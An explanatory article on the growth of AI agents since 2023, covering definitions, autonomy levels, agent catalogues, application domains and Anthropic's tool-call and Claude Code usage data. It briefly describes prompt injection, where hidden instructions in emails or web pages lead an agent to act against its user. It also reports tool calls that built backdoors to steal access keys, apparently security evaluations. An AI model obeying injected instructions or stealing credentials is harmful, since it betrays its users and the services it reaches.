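# The growth of AI agent releases and their application domains since 2023

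## What AI agents are and how they reached the market

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps with limited human involvement. A user might ask it to fix a bug in a program, book a trip or file expense claims, and the agent reads files, visits websites or runs code until it finishes the job or needs an answer from the user. Developers began releasing such systems in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, companies had built agents into chat services, web browsers and business software. Releasing an agent makes it available, deploying it puts it to work in a particular setting, and its use is what it does there. A company can therefore release an agent to millions of people even if few of them ever give it a task.

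### How an agent works

A chatbot answers a message and stops. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax on some orders. A programmer using a chatbot to fix this has to find the relevant code, paste it into the conversation, read the proposed change, copy it into the program and run the tests. If the tests fail, the programmer describes the failure and asks again.

An agent does the work in between. Given the complaint about the tax, it drafts a plan to find the code that computes tax, reproduce the fault, change the code and test the change. It then makes a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, in this case to search the shop's files. The search returns two files that mention tax rates. The model uses this result, called the observation, to choose its next step, perhaps opening the first file. Some steps later it edits a line and runs the tests. Three fail, so it revises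 the edit and runs them again. The cycle ends when the tests pass, when the agent reaches a question that only the programmer can settle, or when it hits a limit the developer set, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an essay of December 2024, describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The feedback allows the agent to correct itself. Without the test results, the model could only guess whether the repair worked, and an early mistake would carry through every later step.

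The model at the centre of an agent is a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as one from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. It produces text and does not run tools itself. To make a tool call, it writes the tool's name and the details the tool needs, such as a file name or a search phrase. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model processes next. This software is called scaffolding, though some developers call it a harness. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) explains that scaffolding supports the model's planning, memory and tool use. Memory here means information held in the model itself or in outside storage, such as a file of notes that the agent can reread later in a long task.

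Small choices in the scaffolding can matter a good deal. When Anthropic's engineers built a coding agent, the model kept getting file locations wrong after it moved to a different folder, because the tool accepted locations relative to the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full locations, and Anthropic reports that the errors stopped. They spent more time on the tools than on the model's written instructions.

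Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates the parts of an agent with the example of an employee who asks one to submit receipts from a business trip. The model reads each photograph and extracts the amount and the vendor. The scaffolding might include a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. The tools include the company's expense system, without which the agent could read a receipt but not file it. The environment determines which files and websites the agent can reach, so the same agent can access different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone. If the expense system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether to fetch the expense policy before it tries again. Asking puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves, checks or can stop the agent's actions while it works.

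An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space, the set of things it can do. A larger action space makes an agent more useful but also more exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them against its user's wishes.

Connecting agents to tools used to be slow because each new data source needed its own connector. To remove that repetition, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes MCP servers, which make data or tools available, and MCP clients, which are the AI applications that connect to them. If the online shop writes one MCP server for its order database, any agent that supports the standard can query the orders. At launch, Anthropic published ready-made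 servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems. The MCP website compares the standard to a USB-C port, which lets one socket serve many devices.

### Competing definitions

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a system an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement in computer science back to the 1970s and also finds it among the leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition, as Lassiter and Bent report it, requires that the language model direct its own process and use of tools. In *Building effective agents*, a note on the Anthropic essay of the same name, Willison complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. The confusion also affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in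 which some participants hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go.

One influential answer gives up on a yes-or-no test. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four properties that raise a system's degree of agency, above all in combination:

- *Underspecification* is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it. The programmer asks for correct tax and does not name the faulty line.
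- *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. An agent that changes the live shop has more of it than one that proposes a change.
- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective, such as passing all the tests.
- *Long-term planning* is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

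Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. A researcher using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the notes, while a more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic. They make no claim about consciousness or moral responsibility, and they insist that the humans who build and run a system remain accountable for what it does.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own customers, uses a narrower definition that does not involve degrees. It defines an agent as any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code or calling an outside service. Anthropic chose this definition because it can see the individual tool calls that customers' software makes through its programming interface, but cannot reliably group them into sessions or work out how a customer built the system around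 them. A test of planning or goal-directedness would need that information. The definition therefore also includes what the company's 2024 essay had called "workflows" and distinguished from agents. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance and the model only fills them in.

Whether ChatGPT counted as an agent in 2024, when it ran the model GPT-4o, depends on the definition. It could hold an open-ended conversation, search the web and summarise what it found. Casper and colleagues, who used the four properties to catalogue agents, included only systems with a meaningfully higher degree of agency than this. They note that many customer-service systems marketed as "agentic" did not qualify for their index. Under the tool-based definition, ChatGPT is an agent whenever it searches the web, because a search is a call to an outside service. So are many of the products excluded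 from the index, including the customer-service assistants of Vonage and Talkdesk, provided that they use tools to look up an order or issue a refund. A catalogue based on the index's criteria can therefore correctly show customer service as a minor field for agents, while a count based on tool calls can correctly include it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the looser criteria checkable. It requires that a system can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, change things on a computer, handle loosely specified tasks and work with at least moderate autonomy. It also requires that the product serve general purposes, a condition unrelated to agency. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, qualifies because it can carry out general tasks by writing code. GitHub Copilot does not, because the index regards it as a coding-only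 agent. The index is therefore not a full census of agents, since it leaves out some of the most familiar coding products.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It sets out five levels, each named after the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to sort companies' agents by risk. It traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, which predates language models, and compares them with the levels of driving automation that regulators use for cars.

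| Level and user's role | Division of work | Control the user must have | Example, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Invocation or approval before the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Taking over the work at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3, consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Giving detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
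| L4, approver | The agent asks only at obstacles or before risky actions | Approving consequential actions | Devin |
| L5, observer | The agent makes every decision | An emergency off switch | Voyager |

The names can be confusing because OpenAI's product Operator sits at L2, not at the operator level. The L5 examples in Feng and colleagues' mid-2025 table are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist. Both are research systems, so the table includes no commercial product at the top of the scale.

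Feng and colleagues imagine one agent at five levels, with the same model, tools and request, to show that the level is a design choice. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search queries. At L2 they divide the reading and data analysis, and the user can edit the agent's plan directly. At L3 the user can only send comments, which the agent uses to revise the plan. At L4 the agent shows its plan without asking for feedback, and interrupts the user when it reaches a login page or to confirm a report format it has already picked. At L5 the user can stop the process but not steer it, and receives a finished report.

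Autonomy in this sense differs from agency, the power to act. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it can have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with dozens of tools can still have low autonomy if it asks for permission before each step. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction using factory robots, which can run for long periods without an operator but only perform the narrow task engineers built them to do.

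The scale is harder to apply to actual products than the table suggests, because a product's level depends on how it is configured. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which resembles a control from L1, even though the agent does much of the planning. With auto-approve switched on, the agent acts without asking, and the product works much closer to L4. In Plan Mode, the user reviews and edits the whole plan at the start and can still intervene later, which has elements of both L2 and L3.

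Feng and colleagues set out to keep autonomy separate from capability, but the test they propose for autonomy would partly measure capability. The test starts an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's autonomy level is based on the least involvement that was enough. A better model needs less help, so its autonomy score would rise even if its developer had changed nothing about when it consults the user.

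### From plugins to OpenClaw, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, Chan and colleagues wrote that systems able to make long chains of decisions in an open-ended environment had "not yet seen widespread public deployment". One step in that direction came on 23 March, when OpenAI announced plugins, which it said would let ChatGPT reach current information, run computations and use other companies' services (*ChatGPT plugins*, 2023). Plugins gave ChatGPT tools, but a person still steered the conversation from one message to the next.

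A week later, on 30 March, the developer Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub (Fortune, 2023). The project's own description (Significant Gravitas, *Auto-GPT*) calls it an experiment in which GPT-4 links one "thought" to the next to reach whatever goal the user sets, so the user no longer had to prompt each step. BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima published in the same weeks, kept a list of tasks, completed them one at a time, added new ones and reordered the list. Fast Company Middle East reports that it was 105 lines long, so the basic loop evidently needed very little code once a capable model was available. Getting dependable work out of the loop was harder. Casper and colleagues left AutoGPT out of their index of systems from 2024 because they classed it as a development framework without a qualifying flagship system.

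In 2024 companies turned the loop into products for particular kinds of work. Cognition, a start-up, introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer", an agent meant to take a programming task from request to finished code, returning to the user mainly for approval. Google added Deep Research to Gemini, an agent feature that plans an investigation, gathers sources and writes a report. Anthropic published its work on computer use, in which a model operates a computer through the screen, clicking the same buttons as a person. This let agents work with software that offers no connection for other programs. MCP, released that November, made such connections easier to build by giving developers a standard method.

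OpenAI's Operator was released at the start of 2025, just after Casper and colleagues' cutoff of 31 December 2024. It brought computer use to a consumer product and let the user take back control partway through a task. Claude Code worked through the terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer, and could act directly on files. ChatGPT agent combined a chat window with an extensive set of tools. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are web browsers with built-in agents. Staufer and colleagues consider such browser agents riskier than a chat service that only searches and summarises, because they can run in the background, start when an event occurs and complete transactions.

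Claude Code, ChatGPT agent, Comet and Atlas were all publicly available by the end of 2025, when Staufer and colleagues closed their list of agents. They sorted agents into three types. Chat agents work through a conversation, and this type includes Claude Code even though it runs in a terminal. Browser agents operate a browser or a whole device. Enterprise agents, such as those customers build in Microsoft Copilot Studio, carry out steps in a business process.

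Rival companies had by then settled on a common way to connect agents to tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a toolmaker could write one server that worked with competing developers' agents. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* names Block and OpenAI as co-founders and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the supporters. The Model Context Protocol blog (2025) reported 10,000 active servers and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that could connect to them.

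In February 2026, Anthropic singled out a change in how agents divide their work. A year earlier, many of the most sophisticated agents had followed a single conversation, but by then there were systems of several agents that ran for hours. In Claude Code, for example, an agent can hand parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel, which Anthropic concedes makes the work harder for a user to follow and steer. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, applies the agent loop to office tasks such as the expense claims described above.

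OpenClaw, the agent that drew the most attention in early 2026, came from outside the large laboratories. It is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and Moltbook is a social network on which such agents post. Staufer and colleagues wrote that the two had "arguably driven attention and concerns around AI agents to new heights", and the concerns included security. They gave no figures for how many people used OpenClaw or for what, and attention is a poor measure of use. Auto-GPT had also attracted a great deal of attention within weeks of its release.

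## Release dates in catalogues of agents

Release dates for agents are easier to find than user numbers, because companies announce launches but seldom publish usage figures. A catalogue of many agents and their release dates can show roughly how fast new agents reached the market and what work their developers intended them to do. Researchers at MIT and other universities have compiled two editions of such a catalogue, the AI Agent Index. The 2024 edition lists 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, and the 2025 edition lists 30 as of 31 December 2025. Recent releases make up a large share of both lists, and both times the researchers concluded that releases were speeding up. But a list of products currently on the market tends to contain more new ones than old ones even when the launch rate is steady, because some older products are no longer available.

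### The 67 systems of the 2024 edition

Casper and colleagues looked for agents between August 2024 and January 2025 by searching the web and academic papers, going through existing lists, and checking the leaderboards of benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests agents on real programming problems. The 67 systems they catalogued include coding tools, agents that control robots and a recruiting product from LinkedIn. Companies built 49 of them and academic groups built 18. The researchers wrote a card with 33 fields of information for each system and asked its developer for corrections, and 36% of developers replied.

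The catalogue used a decision tree based on the four properties of agency to select systems, and some of its branches removed older systems in particular. It excluded any system that was obsolete by the end of 2024, as well as open-source systems that could not compete with others off the shelf, often because of age or narrow scope. ReAct, a research system from 2022, was excluded as uncompetitive. The rule that excluded AutoGPT as a development framework also excluded the commercial products Dust and Lindy. Successive versions of the same system shared one card, so an upgrade did not count as a new release.

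The last branch of the tree let the researchers include systems that failed the strict criteria. They used it only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released to outsiders, such as Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's o3. The timeline of deployed agents therefore includes a few that the public could not yet use.

### The 30 products of the 2025 edition

A year later, Staufer and colleagues set out to study fewer systems in more depth. They began by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in their research modes, to name the most significant agents, which produced 95 candidates. Two experts on the Chinese market looked for gaps in the list, and the researchers compared it with the 2024 edition and with AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products marketed as agentic. They then applied three tests to the candidates.

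The agency test, described in the previous section, requires three tool calls and a minimum level of autonomy. A product passes the impact test if it has at least 10,000 Google searches or, if it is open source, 20,000 stars on GitHub, which programmers use to bookmark projects. It also passes if its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to one of several groups of leading AI companies. To pass the practicality test, a product must be available to the public, usable without software engineering skills, and able to do general-purpose tasks.

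Claude Code passes the impact test on several measures, with a peak of 348,625 searches in a month, 50,700 GitHub stars and a developer valued at $183 billion. An equally capable agent from an unknown start-up would fail the test, so the 2025 edition is a catalogue of prominent products. The researchers warn that smaller agents may follow different patterns.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using only public information. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues attribute the lower response rate to the absence of academic groups, which had responded more readily the year before.

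### What the two timelines show

The systems in the 2024 edition date back to early 2023, and developers deployed about half of them in the second half of 2024. Casper and colleagues described the rate of deployment as "steadily increasing". In the 2025 edition, 24 of the 30 products came out or received a major agentic update in 2024 or 2025. The index's website describes releases as "accelerating sharply".

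The figure of 24 counts both new products and old ones that gained new abilities. A chart by Staufer and colleagues is more useful because it places each product at its first release. The names appear to run in order of release. The AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry dates Salesforce's business agent to 12 September 2024, and its *Claude Code* entry dates Anthropic's coding agent to 24 February 2025. These two dates divide the 30 products into three groups. The rates in the table are calculated from the number of products in each group.

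| First release | Chat | Browser | Enterprise | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to 11 September 2024 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 12 September 2024 to 23 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 24 February to 31 December 2025 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 18 | 1.8 |

The periods do not match calendar half-years, but they narrow down the annual figures. At least 18 and as many as 22 of the 30 products first appeared in 2025, since four of the five products in the middle period could have come out on either side of New Year. The table shows that 23 products came out after early September 2024. If the order is right, almost all of the 24 are new products rather than updates.

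Whether a release counts as a new product depends partly on branding. OpenAI has five entries: ChatGPT, ChatGPT agent, Codex, AgentKit and ChatGPT Atlas. It offered ChatGPT agent inside ChatGPT, but the agent has its own release date because it has its own name. A product that gained the same abilities without a new name would have kept its old date. The ChatGPT entry dates from 2022, before OpenAI announced the plugins that gave it tools, so the chart begins with a product that was not yet an agent.

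Dating products from their first launch affects the order in which the types of agent seem to have arrived. The index's website describes enterprise agents as a second wave that followed chat agents. In the table, four of the 12 chat agents belong to the earliest period, compared with two of the 13 enterprise agents. But those four, ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Claude, all began as chat services. If the chart dated them from when they became agents, chat agents might have no lead. The late arrival of browser agents is easier to trust, because four of the five first appeared after Claude Code.

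The two editions of the AI Agent Index sometimes date the same product differently. The 2025 edition dates Agentforce to 12 September 2024, but the *Agentforce Agents* card from the 2024 edition gives 14 October as the date customers got access. The entry for Claude Code includes both an initial release and a general release three months later, on 22 May 2025. For both products, the choice of date changes the quarter but not the half-year, so half-yearly counts are safer than quarterly ones. Some dates are missing, as on the Index's *Devin* card, where the deployment date field contains only the words "Openly available".

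Neither edition covers 2026. The 2025 edition is the newest on the index's website, and its list was six months old when the researchers presented that edition at a conference in June 2026. OpenClaw, which drew much attention early that year, is not among the 30 agents or the 95 candidates. A catalogue of this kind also cannot include an agent that its developer finishes but decides not to release.

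### Would steady launches look the same?

Suppose developers launch 20 agents a year for two years, and by the end of the second year they have withdrawn half of the first year's agents. A researcher who then lists every agent on the market finds 10 from the first year and 20 from the second, so releases seem to have doubled even though they stayed constant.

More generally, let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of launches in two periods of equal length, and s₁ and s₂ the shares of those launches that make it into the catalogue. The apparent growth is then

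(N₂ × s₂) ÷ (N₁ × s₁).

In the example, N₁ and N₂ are both 20, s₁ is one half and s₂ is 1, so the ratio of N₂s₂ to N₁s₁ is 2. The catalogue shows only these two values, and nobody can recover the number of launches from them without a record of what disappeared.

OpenAI's Operator is well known and was one of the first consumer products to operate a browser for its user, but it appears in neither edition. It was released just too late for the 2024 edition, and a year later it was not among the 95 candidates that Staufer and colleagues considered, although OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Atlas were. The count for early 2025 is therefore one too low.

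The researchers' search methods also favoured recent products. Casper and colleagues did most of their searching in the second half of 2024, when about half of their systems came out, and agents are easier to find while they are in the news. For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked all three chatbots which major new agents had come to market in 2024 and 2025, a question that did not cover agents from 2023. They also asked more broadly about agents "currently available", which still left out any that developers had withdrawn.

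Some choices made the growth look smaller. Dating ChatGPT to 2022 adds a release to the early period that arguably belongs later. An agent released in December 2025 had little time to collect searches or GitHub stars before the count, although one from a large company would qualify on its developer's value alone. Excluding agents built for a single field could have made the growth look larger or smaller, depending on when those agents came out.

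By a rough calculation, these effects could explain the whole increase only if the index were missing two thirds of the earlier systems. The 2024 edition lists about 33 systems from the 18 months before July 2024, or 11 per half-year, and about 34 from the half-year after. If developers had launched 34 every half-year, they would have launched 102 in those 18 months. Casper and colleagues do not report how many systems they dropped as obsolete or outdated. A loss on that scale is hard to rule out for open-source experiments, which people can publish and abandon within weeks.

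The explanation has to account for more missing products in the 2025 edition. Had developers always launched products at the latest rate in the table, about 1.8 a month, they would have launched some 39 comparable products before Agentforce, where the catalogue contains seven, and about ten between Agentforce and Claude Code, where it contains five. Half of those ten would have had to disappear or escape notice within 16 months at most. This is possible, but it seems a lot for products that were prominent enough to qualify. The number of prominent general-purpose agents coming to market probably did rise between 2023 and 2025, though by less than the raw dates suggest.

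Academic papers provide a different check, because a paper stays in the record after the product it describes has gone. According to Staufer and colleagues, more than twice as many papers mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" appeared in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. This supports the direction of the trend but not its size, because researchers may have started using these terms for work they would previously have described differently.

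To measure releases properly, someone would have to log launches as they happen, under fixed criteria, and keep each entry after the product closes. This log would directly give the number of launches and the number of withdrawals, which the index cannot show.

### Why the two editions do not form a series

The number of agents listed fell from 67 to 30 in a year because the later edition used stricter criteria. A growth rate calculated from one edition to the other would therefore not measure how the actual number of agents changed.

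ChatGPT is the clearest example of a system whose status changed between editions. It had less agency than Casper and colleagues required, but the 2025 edition lists it separately, with the earliest release date on the chart. IBM's watsonx did not meet the minimum requirements in 2024, but watsonx Orchestrate is in the 2025 edition. Project Mariner was in the 2024 edition before Google had released it outside the company. A year later, it was a candidate but was not among the 30 systems selected.

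The editions also treat tools for building agents differently. The earlier edition generally excluded them as development frameworks. The later one included enterprise products in which a customer assembles an agent from ready-made parts, such as n8n, Zapier AI Agents and OpenAI's AgentKit. Some of the apparent growth in business agents between the two lists therefore reflects this change in scope. AutoGPT is still in neither list. It was one of the 95 candidates but is not among the 30 agents selected.

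Removing academic projects can also create a false trend. Developers had published the code of 33 of the 67 systems in the 2024 edition (49%), but had opened the software around the model for only seven of the 30 in the 2025 edition (23%). More than half of this apparent fall comes from the absence of academic projects. Academic groups had published the code for 16 of their 18 systems in the 2024 edition, while the share among companies was already 35%, and the 2025 edition consists of company products. The rest of the fall may reflect other changes in the criteria as much as any change in what companies do.

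The details recorded about each agent also changed. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, the researchers kept only nine of the earlier fields unchanged. A comparison over time would need to apply the same tests to the products available at each date. The 2025 candidates could be a starting point, but someone would have to add the agents that had disappeared by then.

### The claim of exponential growth

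*New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight* (2025), published by the advocacy organisation Center for AI Policy soon after the 2024 edition of the index, took the index's chart of deployments as evidence of "an exponential increase in AI agents", a stronger claim than the index's compilers made. Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, for example by doubling every six months. Showing this requires data from several periods, with a roughly constant growth factor across them.

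The fact that about half of the systems came out in the final half-year is not enough to show exponential growth. The table below shows two invented series that both add up to 67 over four half-years. In one, releases double every half-year. In the other, they grow in proportion to the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, which is not exponential because the growth factor keeps falling. The numbers are rounded.

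| Half-year | Doubling | Square numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 4 | 2 |
| Second half of 2023 | 9 | 9 |
| First half of 2024 | 18 | 20 |
| Second half of 2024 | 36 | 36 |
| First half of 2025, if the pattern continued | 71 | 56 |

Both series place 36 of the 67 systems, just over half, in the second half of 2024. They differ by only two systems in any earlier half-year, and a handful of uncertain dates or withdrawn products could shift the counts by more than that. The difference becomes large only when the series are projected forward, as in a prediction of exponential growth. Data for the next half-year from the 2025 edition cannot settle whether growth is exponential, because that edition would have left out many of the 67 systems.

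The Center for AI Policy also applied the word to the capabilities of agents. The index offers even less support for this claim, because its cards include some benchmark results that developers have published but do not track the same abilities over time. The Center's main concern, that developers say little about safety, would matter at any rate of growth.

### What developers built agents to do

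Casper and colleagues divided their 67 systems into software engineering, computer use, scientific research, robotics, general-purpose reasoning and other niche applications. Fifty of them, or 75%, specialised in software engineering or computer use. The Center for AI Policy counted more than a third of the 67, or at least 23, as computer-use agents. By that count, at most 27 of the 50 specialised in software engineering.

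Programming suits agents partly because the work already happens on a computer and an agent can test its own results, as in the example of the online shop. Coding agents were also easy for the index's researchers to find, because one of the leaderboards they searched, SWE-bench, consists of programming tasks. The index's inclusion rules kept out many customer-service products, so the 75% applies only to the systems that met them, not to the whole market.

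In the 2025 edition the domains look quite different. Staufer and colleagues recorded the uses that developers advertise and found three common themes:

- *Research and synthesis*, for 12 of the 30 agents, means finding information and combining it into an answer or report. Both consumer chat agents and enterprise products offer it.
- *Business workflows*, for 11 agents, covers routine processes in personnel, sales, customer support and IT. Most of these are enterprise agents.
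- *Browser or interface operation*, for seven agents, covers tasks such as filling in forms, placing orders and making bookings.

Software engineering is not one of the themes, although the index describes Claude Code's advertised use as "coding agent". The general-purpose test had removed coding-only agents such as GitHub Copilot, so the missing theme does not show that developers lost interest in coding. The 95 candidates included at least a dozen coding tools that did not make the final list, among them Cursor, Devin, Windsurf, Cline and Replit Agent. Including those dozen would make coding at least as common as research and synthesis, the most common theme.

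Agents for other specialised work are missing for the same reason. Harvey, an agent for lawyers, was a candidate, but the rules exclude products built for legal analysis. The 2025 edition therefore provides almost no evidence about whether agents have reached law, medicine or finance.

Advertised uses also don't show how much work an agent does. Salesforce advertises Agentforce for customer service, sales, employee support, research, coaching and appointment scheduling. The list shows the purposes for which Salesforce wants customers, but one of them might account for nearly all the use. A catalogue counts every product once, whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

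### Where agents and their models come from

Developers in the United States built 45 of the 67 systems (67%) in the 2024 edition, and US companies account for 21 of 30 (70%) in the 2025 edition. The two editions define a developer's country differently. Casper and colleagues used a company's location or, for academic projects, the first institution listed for the first author. Staufer and colleagues used the place of incorporation, which can differ from where people do the work. Cognition, the maker of Devin, is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in New York, which doesn't affect a count by country. The definition does matter for Manus, whose developer is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

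Chinese companies made five of the 30 agents: Alibaba's MobileAgent, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Moonshot's Kimi OK Computer, MiniMax Agent and Z.ai's AutoGLM. Apart from Manus, the remaining three came from Germany (SAP and n8n) and Norway (Opera). The 2024 edition covered only systems described in English, and its compilers acknowledged that it contained relatively few systems from outside the West. The 2025 edition added sources in Mandarin and two experts on the Chinese market. A rise in China's share between the editions could therefore be due to a better search. Agents documented only in Japanese, Korean or Arabic could still be missing from both editions.

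Fewer companies make the foundation models than make the agents built on them. Staufer and colleagues report that almost all the agents in the 2025 edition rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. This may be slightly overstated, because they also report that Chinese developers run their own models. If all five Chinese developers do so, at most 25 of the 30 agents depend on the three families. Outside China, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply their own models, and the other companies build on those three companies' models.

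Nine of the 13 enterprise products let the customer choose between models from different suppliers. Agentforce supports models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. HubSpot's Breeze uses only OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically. If OpenAI raised its prices or its service failed, a company using Agentforce could switch to another supplier, while one using Breeze would have to wait for HubSpot to respond.

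Many new agents consist of new scaffolding around an existing model, so the number of releases can rise without a matching rise in the number of independent systems. One change to a widely used model can also affect products from many companies at once. Staufer and colleagues see this reliance on shared models as an advantage for safety testing, since evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. But tests of the model alone can miss faults that arise from the tools and permissions each company adds.

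## Usage records from providers and tool repositories

A catalogue can list an agent that almost nobody uses. The companies that run agents and models have better evidence of use, because their systems log requests, tool calls and how long an agent works before it stops. Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity and OpenRouter have all published analyses of such logs. Public software repositories also record the tools that developers write for agents and how often people download them. Software development is the largest field in most of these records, but its share ranges from about half to nine tenths, partly because the researchers counted different things.

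### Tool calls by Anthropic's customers

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Claude then used the instructions and conversation that came with each call to label the field of work and whether a person appeared to be involved, and to score the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

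Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. A person appeared to be in the loop for 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval.

Of the actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls in this sample, which covers only part of one provider's traffic. The averages don't show how many of these calls were among the 27% with no apparent human involvement. They would be more worrying if all of them were in that group than if a person had approved each one.

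The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent might have been moderating a person's message without anyone directing the agent. The figure may also miss some involvement, because a company may have an employee review the agent's work afterwards, where Anthropic cannot see it.

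Anthropic also cannot tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. One of the riskiest groups, with an average risk score of 6.0, involved building hidden backdoors to steal the keys that give access to software services. Anthropic believes that many of these calls were security evaluations. A group of cryptocurrency trades had an average autonomy score of 7.7, but Anthropic does not know whether anyone's money moved. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group of actions that only a few customers perform, so a rare but dangerous use would not appear.

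People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who supervise less closely.

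### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic can follow complete sessions in Claude Code because it runs the product. It measured the length of each turn, which begins when the agent starts work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same, so the increase came from a very small share of turns.

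After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic offers two possible reasons. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Newcomers could bring down the length of the longest turns even if existing users changed nothing. If newcomers accounted for half of all turns and never ran a long one, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of turns by existing users, and the cutoff would fall. Growth in the number of users could also have hidden part of the earlier rise in turn length.

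As users gained experience, they gave Claude Code more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with new users approving each action in advance and experienced users watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

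Part of the difference may arise because the heaviest users wanted more automation from the start. The auto-approve figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so someone would have had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study appeared on 18 February.

Interruptions also don't measure attention very well. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), but 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. When nobody interrupts, one cannot tell from the logs whether the user watched the work and approved of it or was away.

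Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). These pauses limit the agent's autonomy even when auto-approve is on, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

### The "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If this is right, changes in users' habits or settings could make agents much more autonomous without any new model.

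Anthropic's argument rests partly on the smooth rise in the longest turns, since it would expect a jump at each release if better models alone had caused the rise. It also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Finally, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and the longest turns are far shorter than that.

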